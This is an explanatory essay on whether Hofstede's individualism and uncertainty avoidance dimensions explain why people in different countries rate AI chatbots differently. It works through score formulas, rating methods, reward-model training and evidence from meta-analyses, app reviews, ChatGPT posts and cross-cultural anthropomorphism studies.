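# Do individualism and uncertainty avoidance shape how people rate AI chatbot responses?

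## Cultural dimensions and chatbot ratings: what is being compared

Companies and researchers ask people in many countries to rate AI chatbots, which are programs that answer written questions and converse in ordinary language, and the average ratings differ between countries. A common explanation uses cultural dimensions, which are scales that place whole societies by their average answers to survey questions about values. The best known come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and researchers who study chatbots often use two of his, individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Whether these two dimensions shape the ratings is disputed.

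In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with the same chatbot for about four minutes and then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

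That difference of 0.69 points is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, so many people in the second group rated the chatbot higher than many in the first. The two groups were also identified from the ten averages themselves, which makes the gap look clearer than it would have if the groups had been fixed in advance. The scale measures anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to the chatbot, rather than approval of it. A separate survey question asked whether participants would have liked a more or a less humanlike chatbot.

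### Where Hofstede's dimensions come from

In the 1970s, by his own account in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede had access to more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He struggled for a long time to find patterns across individual employees, but the data made much more sense once he averaged the answers within each country and compared the averages. IBM's staff suited this comparison because people who do similar work for the same firm tend to have similar levels of education, so nationality accounts for a large part of the remaining differences between them.

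The original work, published in 1980, had four dimensions. A fifth came out of a survey of Chinese values by Michael Harris Bond in Hong Kong, as Hofstede recounts in a history of his questionnaires, and by 2010 there were six:

- Power distance: how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism: how far a society expects people to look after themselves and not depend on a close group.
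- Masculinity: how strongly a society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material reward.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguous or unpredictable situations.
- Long-term orientation: how far a society encourages thrift and effort as preparation for the future.
- Indulgence: how freely a society lets people follow ordinary desires and enjoy life.

The opposite of individualism is collectivism, where people belong to a tight group, typically an extended family, that supports them and can call on their loyalty. The dimension concerns this tie and has little to do with selfishness; a person in an individualist society may be very generous to strangers. Hofstede reports that individualist countries tend to have weaker family ties, that their people walk faster and use the word "I" more often, and that these countries are richer. The link with wealth complicates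 any comparison of ratings, because rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides values.

Uncertainty avoidance concerns ambiguity rather than risk. Hofstede describes it as the level of stress in a society in the face of an unknown future, and he finds that high scores go with more laws and rules and with belief in experts. They also go with faster driving, which would be strange if the dimension measured fear of danger. A bet on a fair coin is risky but not ambiguous, whereas an unfamiliar program whose answers may or may not be true is ambiguous even when the stakes are low.

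All six dimensions describe societies. Hofstede warns against assuming that a country's position applies to each person who lives there, a mistake sociologists call the ecological fallacy. Answers to two questions may be positively correlated across country averages but uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, across individuals. In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, his son and co-author, Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), urged readers to spread the word that the Hofstedes' questionnaire is "*not* an individual-level questionnaire". Researchers who want a score for each participant use other questionnaires, which measure what are called personal cultural values.

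### How a country gets its score

A country score is a single number for a country on one dimension. Researchers can compute one from new data with the Values Survey Module 2013, which covers all six dimensions and is free for research. The official page, *VSM 2013*, also offers more than twenty translations, supplied by other researchers and posted without quality control.

The module has 24 questions about values, four for each dimension, and six about the respondent. Every value question has five possible answers, numbered 1 to 5. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, who put the questions to AI models instead of people, print the formulas. For the two dimensions that matter most here they are:

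Individualism = 35 × (m4 − m1) + 35 × (m9 − m6) + C

Uncertainty avoidance = 40 × (m18 − m15) + 25 × (m21 − m24) + C

Each m is a country's mean answer to the question with that number, and C is a constant that has its own value for each dimension. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, take the same four individualism questions and the same weight of 35 from the module's manual. The table below paraphrases the questions in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) and adds mean answers for two invented countries.

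| Question | What 1 and 5 stand for | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for personal or home life | utmost importance / very little or none | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4. Security of employment | same | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 6. Interesting work | same | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 9. A job that family and friends respect | same | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 15. How often you feel nervous or tense | always / never | 3.2 | 2.8 |
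| 18. Your state of health | very good / very poor | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 21. A manager can be good without precise answers to every question | strongly agree / strongly disagree | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 24. Nobody should break company rules, even for the company's good | strongly agree / strongly disagree | 3.0 | 2.4 |

For individualism, Country A gets 35 × 0.4 + 35 × 0.9 = 45.5 before the constant is added, and Country B gets 35 × (−0.3) + 35 × 0.2 = −3.5. People in A care more about free time and interesting work than about security and a respected job. People in B care more about security than free time, and value interesting work and a respected job almost equally. Adding a constant of 30 gives scores of 75.5 and 26.5. For uncertainty avoidance, the sums are −63 for A and −1 for B, and adding a constant of 80 gives 17 and 79. Country B scores higher because its people are more nervous, report worse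 health, have less patience with managers who lack answers, and are more attached to rules.

The constant shifts every country's score in a survey by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distance between countries. Researchers choose it to bring the scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to line them up with Hofstede's older figures. A survey in one country alone therefore produces no meaningful score. A score is high or low only relative to another country's, ideally one where the respondents have similar ages, education and occupations.

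Each bracket subtracts one mean from another, so a country's habit of circling low numbers on every question cancels out. An ordinary chatbot rating involves no such subtraction. The weights also magnify small differences, so a shift of a tenth of a point in a country's mean on one individualism question moves its score by 3.5 points. If answers to each question vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, a score from the manual's recommended sample of 50 people has a standard error of about ten points.

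Researchers without room for 24 extra questions can look up published country scores instead. Hofstede's website lists them in its *Dimension data matrix*, where a few countries fall outside the intended range. Malaysia, for example, scores 104 on power distance in the unadjusted data. The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights, has a different set. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it updated its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in 2023, based on a replication in 56 countries. Two papers may therefore give the same country different individualism scores even though both cite a standard source. The quality of all these scores is also disputed, and Gerlach and Eriksson found that the questions within the three scales they tested were only weakly related to one another.

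None of the eight questions in the table is about machines, technology or conversation. A researcher who proposes that the dimensions affect chatbot ratings therefore has to explain how general values about work, rules and family would influence a person's judgement of a program.

### What people do when they rate a chatbot

Researchers often use an agreement scale. Participants read a statement such as "I trust this chatbot" and pick one of five or seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which researchers convert to numbers and average. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a similar scale with opposite words at its two ends. With either scale, participants rate whatever the researcher has chosen to ask about. In that study, 75% of participants put the chatbot on the conscious side of the scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own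 words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

With a sliding scale, participants drag a marker along a line, and the software records its position, often as a number from 0 to 100. This picks up finer differences in opinion, but a 70 has no agreed meaning, and two people who think equally well of a response can put the marker in quite different places.

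In a forced choice, participants see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best, so it does not matter how generous they are with high ratings. However, the choice records only which response they preferred, not how good they thought it was. People in two countries could make identical choices even if one group was pleased with the responses and the other was not.

After a conversation, participants usually rate trust or satisfaction on agreement scales as well, but they are now judging an experience. Some researchers also measure behaviour. In their second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues combined survey questions about trust with a Trust Game, in which a player decides how much money to give a partner who may or may not return a share. They also analysed the chat logs for signs of engagement.

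Studies differ in what people rate as much as in the scale they use. A reader can judge whether a single written response is correct, clear or polite. Speed, the flow of a conversation and whether the program keeps track of what the user meant are qualities of the chatbot as a whole, and these were what participants talked about when they could choose their own words. Transcripts fall between the two. In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), people read conversations in which an AI model had played both the user and the chatbot, and rated the chatbot for likability, humanlikeness and trust without talking to it. The study had 2,240 such conversations, 628 raters in the United States and another 3,646 across the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria.

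The two studies found opposite effects when chatbots behaved in more human ways. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made their chatbot warmer, chattier and more human in presentation, the people who talked to it rated it 0.386 points more humanlike on the five-point scale than the plainest version. Anthis and colleagues had their simulated chatbots validate the user's feelings, claim a relationship or profess emotions, and readers in the four-country study found these chatbots less humanlike than the others. Those readers were outsiders to the conversation, but this cannot fully explain the contrast, because the behaviours overlapped only in part. One study used a human-looking icon and a varying delay before replies, while the other included chatbots that called the user "dear". Still, a gap between countries in ratings of transcripts is weak evidence of a gap in live use, and vice versa.

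General attitudes to AI are even further removed from ratings of chatbot responses. People who have never used a chatbot can answer survey questions about whether AI will do more good than harm, or how they would feel about a chatbot in an imagined situation. Such attitudes may well influence ratings, but someone who is wary of AI can still find a particular answer excellent, so a national difference in attitudes does not establish a difference in ratings.

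### Why the ratings matter

More than a billion people use chatbots, and human ratings help to decide how those chatbots answer. A standard method of training starts from forced choices between pairs of responses. Developers use the choices to fit a second program, known as a reward model, which gives every response a number, r. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is then, by the usual formula,

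P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one response scores a point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is 73%. Once the scores fit the raters' choices, developers adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

In this basic form, the formula doesn't account for who the rater was. Suppose 80% of the raters live in a country where 70% of people prefer A, and the other 20% live in a country where only 30% do. Overall, 62% of the choices go to A, and the reward model scores A about half a point higher than B. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A's style for everyone, including people in the second country, where most preferred B.

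People also use ratings to compare finished models. Public leaderboards collect votes on pairs of chatbots and rank them with the same kind of formula, and companies compare average scores when they decide which version to release. If a company tested one chatbot in Indonesia and Brazil and a rival in Germany and Japan, it could mistake a 0.69-point difference in humanlikeness between the two groups of raters for a difference between the products.

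The right response to a gap in ratings between two countries depends on its cause. If people in the two countries want different things, a developer has a reason to build a chatbot that behaves differently in each. If they want the same thing but use the rating scale differently, only the ratings need correcting, and changing the chatbot would make it worse for one of the groups.

### Four explanations of a rating gap

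Researchers explain gaps between countries' chatbot ratings in four main ways. One explanation is that the gaps arise mainly because differences in individualism and uncertainty avoidance, two of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, lead people to expect different things of a chatbot. Culture may instead affect ratings through other features of a society, such as religious traditions that attribute a spirit to objects. The gaps may also reflect response style, meaning that people use rating scales differently whatever the subject, so those with the same opinion give different numbers. Finally, the cause may be personal or local circumstances, such as a rater's age, experience with AI, or the quality of the chatbot in the local language.

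## The case that individualism and uncertainty avoidance shape ratings

This view is easier to defend as a claim about how much people value each quality of a chatbot than as a claim that people in some countries like chatbots less. Two people may both notice that a chatbot is friendly but hard to use, and still rate it differently because friendliness matters more to one and ease of use to the other. If values about family, work and rules influence how much each quality matters, countries with different average values will give the same chatbot different average ratings.

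### From general values to a rating

Individualism may shape ratings because it affects how people decide whom to trust. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, describe people with collectivist values as extending loyalty, respect and trust to members of their own group, while individualists feel no such obligation and value autonomy. A chatbot that greets the user warmly and answers with sympathy gives signals that normally come from another person. Someone who bases trust on relationships is likely to treat these signals as a reason to trust the program. Someone who judges a service by its results is likely to give them less weight and ask whether the answer solved the problem. If so, seeming human should raise trust more in collectivist countries, and usefulness should raise it more in individualist ones.

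The argument's obvious weak point is that a chatbot belongs to nobody's family or village, so a strict collectivist might treat it as an outsider however warmly it talks. The argument must also assume that humanlike behaviour makes a program seem less of an outsider, and only data on trust can show whether it does.

Individualism could also affect what people are willing to say. Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman (2021), in *Does Culture Matter?*, reasoned that people in collectivist cultures try to preserve harmony and avoid confrontation, while those in individualist cultures appreciate honest opinions, so they predicted lower ratings from individualist countries. This argument applies to any product, and it resembles the response-style explanation, because a polite rater and a critical one may privately hold the same opinion.

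A chatbot's user cannot be sure whether the next answer will be true or how the program arrived at it. In societies with high uncertainty avoidance, where ambiguity causes more discomfort, people should look harder for anything that reduces it, such as clear instructions, predictable behaviour and signs of reliability. These features should therefore increase trust more than they do elsewhere. People in these societies should also respond less favourably to unfamiliar chatbots, at least until they get used to them.

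People high in uncertainty avoidance might prefer answers that sound confident to answers full of qualifications, but this prediction is less secure. A person who hates unpleasant surprises has good reason to distrust a program that sounds certain and turns out to be wrong, and might be glad of a warning. Evidence about ease of use doesn't show which kind of answer they prefer, since a chatbot can be very easy to use and still hedge every answer.

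### What forty publications show about trust

Gupta and Chauhan (2026) tested both dimensions in *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis that statistically combines results from earlier studies. They searched three databases for English-language work published up to December 2024 and found forty publications that gave sample sizes and either correlations or figures they could convert into correlations.

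Their model has two routes to trust. On the emotional route, a chatbot's empathy, intelligence, interactivity and social presence (the sense that somebody is there) make it seem more human, and seeming human raises trust. On the rational route, trust depends on usefulness, service quality and ease of use. The combined results supported both routes. Gupta and Chauhan then examined whether culture changes the strength of the links, and found that:

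- the link from anthropomorphism to trust weakens as individualism rises;
- the link from ease of use to trust strengthens as uncertainty avoidance rises;
- anthropomorphism does more for trust in Eastern cultures, and usefulness does more for it in Western ones;
- social presence does more to make a chatbot seem human in Western cultures.

The first three results match the theory's predictions. The last fits less well, because one might expect people who care most about relationships to respond most to a sense of company.

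In this kind of moderator analysis, each study contributes one correlation, calculated among its own participants. The researchers assign each study a score for its country and fit a line through the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the line slopes downwards, the correlation is weaker in countries with higher scores. The figures below are invented to show the calculation and are not Gupta and Chauhan's.

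| Invented study | Individualism score of the country | Correlation between humanlikeness and trust | Average trust rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Q | 40 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| R | 70 | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| S | 90 | 0.32 | 3.5 |

The line through these four points is

correlation = 0.68 − 0.004 × individualism

so ten extra points of individualism take 0.04 off the correlation. In country P, a participant who finds the chatbot one standard deviation more humanlike than average tends to trust it 0.60 standard deviations more than average. In country S the figure is 0.32.

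The calculation does not use the last column. Countries P and S have the same average trust, and average trust is unrelated to individualism across the four countries, yet the moderator effect is as strong as it could be. Gupta and Chauhan's findings are also moderator effects. They concern the links between ratings, and do not show that people in collectivist countries trust chatbots more or that people high in uncertainty avoidance trust them less.

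A difference in how strongly humanlikeness is linked to trust can still make average trust ratings differ between countries, but which country rates higher depends on the chatbot. If the correlations in the table reflect cause and effect, and trust ratings have a standard deviation of one point in both countries, a chatbot one standard deviation more humanlike than usual would average 4.10 in P and 3.82 in S. A chatbot one standard deviation less humanlike than usual would average 2.90 in P and 3.18 in S.

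These findings also do not explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot seemed more humanlike to people in some countries than in others. The link in Gupta and Chauhan's model runs from perceived humanlikeness to trust, so it does not cover what causes people to perceive a chatbot as more or less humanlike.

If everyone in a country adds half a point to every rating, however, the correlations stay the same, so national generosity cannot create a moderator effect. Generosity that varies from person to person is a bigger problem, because if some participants agree with nearly every statement and others with few, any two sets of ratings will be correlated. But this should strengthen all the correlations in a country, and Gupta and Chauhan found some stronger in the East and others stronger in the West.

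Other differences between the countries are harder to rule out. A study from a more collectivist country may also involve poorer participants, people with less experience of AI, or a different kind of chatbot, and the line fitted to the correlations would reflect these differences too. The comparison of East and West adds little independent support, because Western countries tend to be more individualist. The effects could also be due to chance. The model contains eight links, which allows sixteen tests with two dimensions, and about one in twenty such tests will look significant when there is no real effect. Chance is less likely because both effects run in the predicted direction, but it remains possible with so few countries in the data.

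Other meta-analyses give the two dimensions uneven support. Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, combined 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Their main outcome was the intention to use ChatGPT, not trust in it. They expected credibility to matter more where uncertainty avoidance is high, because ChatGPT's workings are opaque and its answers vary, but they report no significant effect of uncertainty avoidance. They also proposed individualism as a moderator but do not list it among the dimensions they analysed. The significant cultural effects they report involve power distance, achievement orientation (another name for Hofstede's masculinity) and indulgence. For example, perceived usefulness was more strongly linked to the intention to use ChatGPT in more indulgent countries.

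In *The dark side of artificial intelligence in marketing*, Barari, Ferm and colleagues studied customers' negative reactions to AI in general, including voice assistants and robots. In their 45 studies, with 19,503 participants, people who saw more risk in an AI product or worried more about privacy trusted it less. The moderator coefficients for the link between risk and trust were 0.196 for uncertainty avoidance and 0.113 for individualism. For the link between privacy concerns and trust, they were 0.163 and 0.148. Barari and colleagues conclude that perceived risk and privacy concerns reduce trust more where uncertainty avoidance or individualism is high.

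For uncertainty avoidance, that is what the theory predicts, but the signs of the coefficients leave some doubt about this. The links are negative (−0.29 for risk and −0.23 for privacy), and adding a positive number to a negative correlation moves it towards zero, which would mean less damage. The conclusion holds only if Barari and colleagues dropped the minus signs before running the analysis, which their description of the method does not mention.

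### Values measured person by person

A study within one country avoids many of these problems. Participants share the same laws and economy, and researchers can measure each person's cultural values instead of assigning a country score. Gupta and colleagues did this with 387 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Participants said how much they agreed with statements about groups, such as that group success matters more than individual success. The statements about uncertainty avoidance concerned rules, order and detailed instructions at work. Participants then read seven scenarios in which they and a friend with a similar education and career got different results from an automated system. In one, a banking app charged the friend a higher interest rate. In another, an airport kiosk sent the friend to an immigration officer but let the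 participant through. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to question each outcome, once imagining a friend of a different race and once a friend of a different gender.

For each extra point on the five-point collectivism scale, the likelihood of questioning the system rose by 0.23 points in the scenarios about race and 0.18 in those about gender. The increases for uncertainty avoidance were 0.19 and 0.13. Gupta and colleagues had predicted all four increases. They argued that collectivists think about the consequences for other people, and that people high in uncertainty avoidance are uncomfortable with irregularities such as biased recommendations.

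Collectivists were the more critical raters in these scenarios, contrary to the idea that they are lenient. The design may have encouraged this, because the victim was always the participant's friend, and the collectivism scale measures something close to loyalty to friends. An unfair result for a stranger, or a poor answer that harmed nobody, might not have had the same effect.

The evidence for uncertainty avoidance is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Each participant gave seven answers for each type of bias, and the published test statistics indicate that the analysis treated the roughly 2,700 answers almost as if they came from 2,700 people. But answers from the same person tend to be similar. If they correlated at 0.5, which is plausible, the true standard errors would be about twice as large. Both collectivism effects would still be significant, as would the effect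 of uncertainty avoidance in the scenarios about race, but its effect in the scenarios about gender would not.

A tendency to agree with survey statements could also have contributed. On all the uncertainty avoidance questions that Gupta and colleagues kept, a higher number indicates more uncertainty avoidance, so a participant who tends to pick high numbers would appear both to value rules and to question the system.

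More fundamentally, nobody in this study rated a chatbot. The participants imagined outcomes from loan, travel and health apps and said what they would do about unfairness. The results show that people with different personal values can react differently to the same automated decision, which the theory requires, but not that countries differ for the same reason.

### App reviews and posts about ChatGPT

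Evidence on the level of ratings comes from what people write online. Fischer and colleagues studied reviews in Apple's app store before ChatGPT existed. They collected 647,141 reviews of 15 apps, including Spotify, Google Maps and TikTok, written between September 2019 and March 2020. They analyzed a sample of 3,120 reviews, with 390 from each of eight countries.

They chose the countries so that the two dimensions would vary separately. France and Germany score high on both, the United States and the United Kingdom only on individualism, Mexico and Pakistan only on uncertainty avoidance, and China and Singapore score low on both. In a haphazard set of countries, the two dimensions might rise and fall together, making it impossible to tell which one was responsible for a difference in ratings.

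Reviewers in the individualist countries gave lower ratings, as predicted (p = 0.003), but the effect was small. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.18 stars on a five-star scale. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.68, so individualism accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation. Fischer and colleagues also expected lower ratings where uncertainty avoidance was high, based on earlier research on hotel reviews, but they found no significant effect (p = 0.14).

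Other results fit the idea that individualists are more outspoken. Reviews from individualist countries were longer, and the feelings in them ranged more widely from very positive to very negative. Fischer and colleagues also predicted that star ratings would vary more in individualist countries, but they did not. The researchers acknowledge that income, education or distance between the countries could explain the differences, since they controlled for none of these. iPhones are also much rarer in Pakistan than in the United States, and Pakistani iPhone owners may have little in common with the people whose answers produced Pakistan's country scores.

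Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, covered far more countries and studied responses to a chatbot. They collected 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT by 1.6 million people in 117 countries, all written in the two months after its launch on 30 November 2022. An AI model classified each post as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT and its impact, and its labels matched a human coder's on 87% of a test sample. The researchers worked out users' countries and occupations from their profiles and added each country's scores for individualism, uncertainty avoidance and power distance.

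They found that posts from more individualist countries were more negative, although they had expected the opposite because a survey in the United States had linked individualism to favourable attitudes to AI. With each extra point of individualism, the log-odds of a negative rather than a neutral post rose by 0.006, and the log-odds of a positive rather than a neutral post fell by 0.003. Between two countries 50 points apart, the odds of a negative post are therefore about 35% higher in the more individualist country, and the odds of a positive one are about 14% lower.

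Timing does not explain this result. People in individualist countries joined the discussion earlier, when posts were generally more favourable, so joining early should have made them look more positive.

A 50-point higher uncertainty avoidance score was associated with about 10% lower odds of a positive post (coefficient −0.002). Uncertainty avoidance had no significant association with negative posts, and it did not delay people's first post about ChatGPT. This looks more like reserve than hostility, and it may have more to do with Twitter than with ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that people in countries high in uncertainty avoidance worry more about privacy on social media and may be slower to express strong opinions there.

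The effect is also modest compared with that of occupation. A one-unit rise in the writing skill a job requires lowered the odds of a positive post by about as much as a 50-point rise in uncertainty avoidance did. People in more mathematical jobs were more positive.

In both the posts and the app reviews, people in individualist countries are somewhat more critical, which is the best evidence that either dimension affects how favourable people's judgements are. However, Rauchfleisch and colleagues did not include national wealth in their model, and rich countries tend to be individualist. The people who posted also chose to give an opinion, often about jobs, schools or art rather than the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

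### Explanations that arrive after the result

Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that individualists saw ChatGPT as a threat to their autonomy, creativity and jobs, whereas collectivists thought of its benefits to the community. This is plausible, but so was their original prediction that individualists would welcome the new technology. When a cultural dimension can explain both a result and its opposite, researchers need to commit to one prediction in advance.

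For *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) surveyed 117 Serbs and 112 Germans about ChatGPT. They predicted that Germans would be more positive, partly because Serbia has the higher country score for uncertainty avoidance. As predicted, Germans agreed more that ChatGPT was a good personal assistant (by 0.20 points) and learning tool (by 0.35). Serbs were more worried that it would impair people's thinking (by 0.75) or endanger humanity (by 0.31).

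The correct prediction supports the theory, but several other causes could have produced the same result. The Germans scored a full standard deviation higher than the Serbs on a short test of AI knowledge. About two thirds of the Germans had a university degree, compared with fewer than a third of the Serbs, and 37% of the Germans were women, compared with 71% of the Serbs. The researchers also did not check measurement invariance, so it is uncertain whether the questions measured the same things in both languages.

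The study did not measure uncertainty avoidance either, but it measured a similar trait, need for closure, which is a personal preference for order and predictability and a dislike of ambiguity. The Serbs scored higher on it. If dislike of ambiguity lay behind their worries about ChatGPT, we would expect people with a greater need for closure to be more negative within each country too. This was the paper's closest test of the mechanism, and the main analysis found no direct effect of need for closure on attitudes to ChatGPT in either group. The result does not refute the theory, because the samples were small and the five-question scale was not very reliable.

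Jovančević and colleagues first mention power distance after presenting their results, to explain why Serbs scored higher on authoritarianism and on support for social hierarchy. They also use it, together with individualism, to explain why German men were more worried than German women that ChatGPT would impair people's thinking, while Serbian men and women did not differ significantly. In the introduction, they mention individualism as one reason to compare the two countries but don't predict how it would affect men and women.

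The proposed explanation is that German men and women have similar opportunities with technology but learn to assess its risks differently, while Serbia's more hierarchical norms lead both sexes to similar views. But strict gender roles would have explained a disagreement between Serbian men and women just as well. In the paper's first study, which had 472 Serbian participants, women were in fact 0.39 points more worried than men about ChatGPT's effect on thinking. The second Serbian sample included only 32 men, so the similarity that power distance and individualism were supposed to explain may not exist.

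## The case that culture matters, but through other routes

Culture could affect chatbot ratings even if individualism and uncertainty avoidance do not. Hofstede's dimensions mostly describe how people relate to one another. Reactions to a chatbot may depend more on how people relate to nonhuman things, and some psychologists study whether this varies by culture.

### Independent and interdependent selves

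Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, start from two models of the self that are well established in cultural psychology. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from others and their surroundings. They act on their own goals and feelings, and treat the environment as a background they can change. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to others and their surroundings, and adjust to what a situation requires.

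These models overlap with individualism and collectivism, and researchers often treat them as aspects of the same thing. But in this work "the environment" includes objects as well as people, and a person's loyalty to family is weak evidence of whether they could feel connected to a machine. Ge and colleagues considered the existing questionnaires on individualism relevant but too indirect, so they designed their own measure.

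In their pilot study, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people looked at seven pictures of a person and the environment, with arrows of different sizes running between them, and picked the one closest to their ideal. The pictures ranged from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. Both American groups differed significantly from the Chinese group, but not from each other. The groups' answers overlapped a good deal, and group membership accounted for only 7% of the variation.

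The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one imaginary future AI, which might manage a home, help a team work together or monitor endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control this AI and to feel connected with it. Then, from each of nine pairs of descriptions, they chose the one closer to their ideal AI. One description in each pair gave the AI more capacity to influence people. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

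| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Chose an AI that needs care as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Chose an AI that sets the terms of the interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |
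| Average over all nine pairs | 24% | 36% | 68% |

Chinese participants still wanted control, with an average of 3.72, well above the middle of the scale. The groups disagreed much more about what an AI should be like than about control. Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in the importance of control, 17% for connection and 33% for the choices between descriptions.

The Chinese group scored higher on connection but lower on control, so a habit of picking high numbers cannot explain these results. The Chinese participants were younger than the Americans and more likely to be men, but the differences in scores remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

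The two American groups would receive the same country score for individualism, but African Americans wanted more connection with AI than European Americans did, and more often chose an AI that could influence people. Ge and colleagues had predicted that African Americans would fall between the other two groups, because earlier research suggested that they draw on both models of the self.

Ge and colleagues measured ideal relations with the environment in the pilot study and wishes about AI in the main study, and they recruited different participants for each. We therefore cannot tell whether the people with more interdependent ideals were the ones who wanted a closer connection with AI. The Chinese and American groups differed on both measures, but they would also differ in many ways unrelated to models of the self.

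### A readiness to see technology as human

Anthropomorphism is a more specific explanation. Setionago (2025) reports in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* that Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked 1,659 people in two studies how they felt about social contact with chatbots.

The first study involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent. They estimated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups preferred the friend, but the preference was smaller among students of East Asian descent (1.60 standard deviations) than among those of European descent (2.85).

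The students then all read the same text exchange. Folk and colleagues told some of them that it was between two people, and others that it was between a person and a chatbot. They told everyone that the person had come away feeling emotionally connected. Students approved less when they thought the partner was a chatbot, by 0.88 standard deviations among those of East Asian descent and 1.26 among the others.

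A general tendency to rate generously cancels out in this comparison, so it cannot explain why the drop was smaller in one group. Students of East Asian descent who were born outside Canada also expected to enjoy the chatbot more than those born in Canada (2.83 versus 2.56), which suggests that upbringing matters.

For the second study, Folk and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and surveyed 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults. The Americans expected to enjoy a conversation with a stranger more than one with a chatbot, while the Chinese preferred the chatbot. Relative to human partners, Japanese participants also viewed the chatbot more favourably than Americans did.

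Their reactions to somebody else's bond with a chatbot were less uniform. Chinese participants approved about equally whether the partner was a chatbot or a human. American and Japanese participants approved less when it was a chatbot, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them. The countries also did not differ significantly in how much more unnerving participants found the chatbot version. The idea that East Asians are more open to chatbots therefore holds for how much people expected to enjoy talking to one, but otherwise mainly for China.

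Folk and colleagues attribute the gap in expected enjoyment to people in China and Japan being more inclined to anthropomorphize technology. Both groups scored higher than Americans on a questionnaire about this, and the difference statistically accounted for part of the gap.

### What a mediation analysis computes

Anthropomorphism is the proposed mediator, the variable through which culture is supposed to affect enjoyment. The analysis divides the gap between two groups into a part that runs through anthropomorphism, which is the part "accounted for", and a remainder.

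Suppose people in country A anthropomorphize technology 0.5 points more than people in country B, and expect to enjoy a chatbot 0.5 points more. Suppose also that when we compare people within the same country, each extra point of anthropomorphism goes with 0.5 points more expected enjoyment. Then

indirect effect = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

direct effect = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

Anthropomorphism accounts for half of the gap (the indirect effect), and the other half remains when we compare people who anthropomorphize equally. Researchers usually estimate how certain the indirect effect is by drawing thousands of random samples from their own participants and repeating the calculation on each. They call the effect significant if the middle 95% of the results do not include zero.

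In Folk and colleagues' Canadian study, the full anthropomorphism questionnaire did not significantly account for the gap in expected enjoyment (p = 0.13). They then chose a single question from it, about whether the average robot has consciousness, which accounted for only about 11% of the gap (an indirect effect of 0.06 and a direct effect of 0.49). The second study is better evidence, because the researchers preregistered the analysis and used a new eight-question measure. The indirect effect was significant in comparisons of Americans with both Chinese and Japanese participants.

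Ge and colleagues ran a similar analysis with two mediators, the importance of control and the importance of connection. Chinese participants wanted AI to have more capacity to influence people than European Americans did, by 1.27 standard deviations. Control accounted for 0.17 of this difference and connection for 0.39, which left 0.71 unexplained. But the mediators and the outcome are nearly the same thing. Someone who says that connection with AI is important will prefer an AI that "maintains a personal connection with people", which was one of the nine choices. The analysis is therefore better evidence that participants were consistent than of why they held these wishes.

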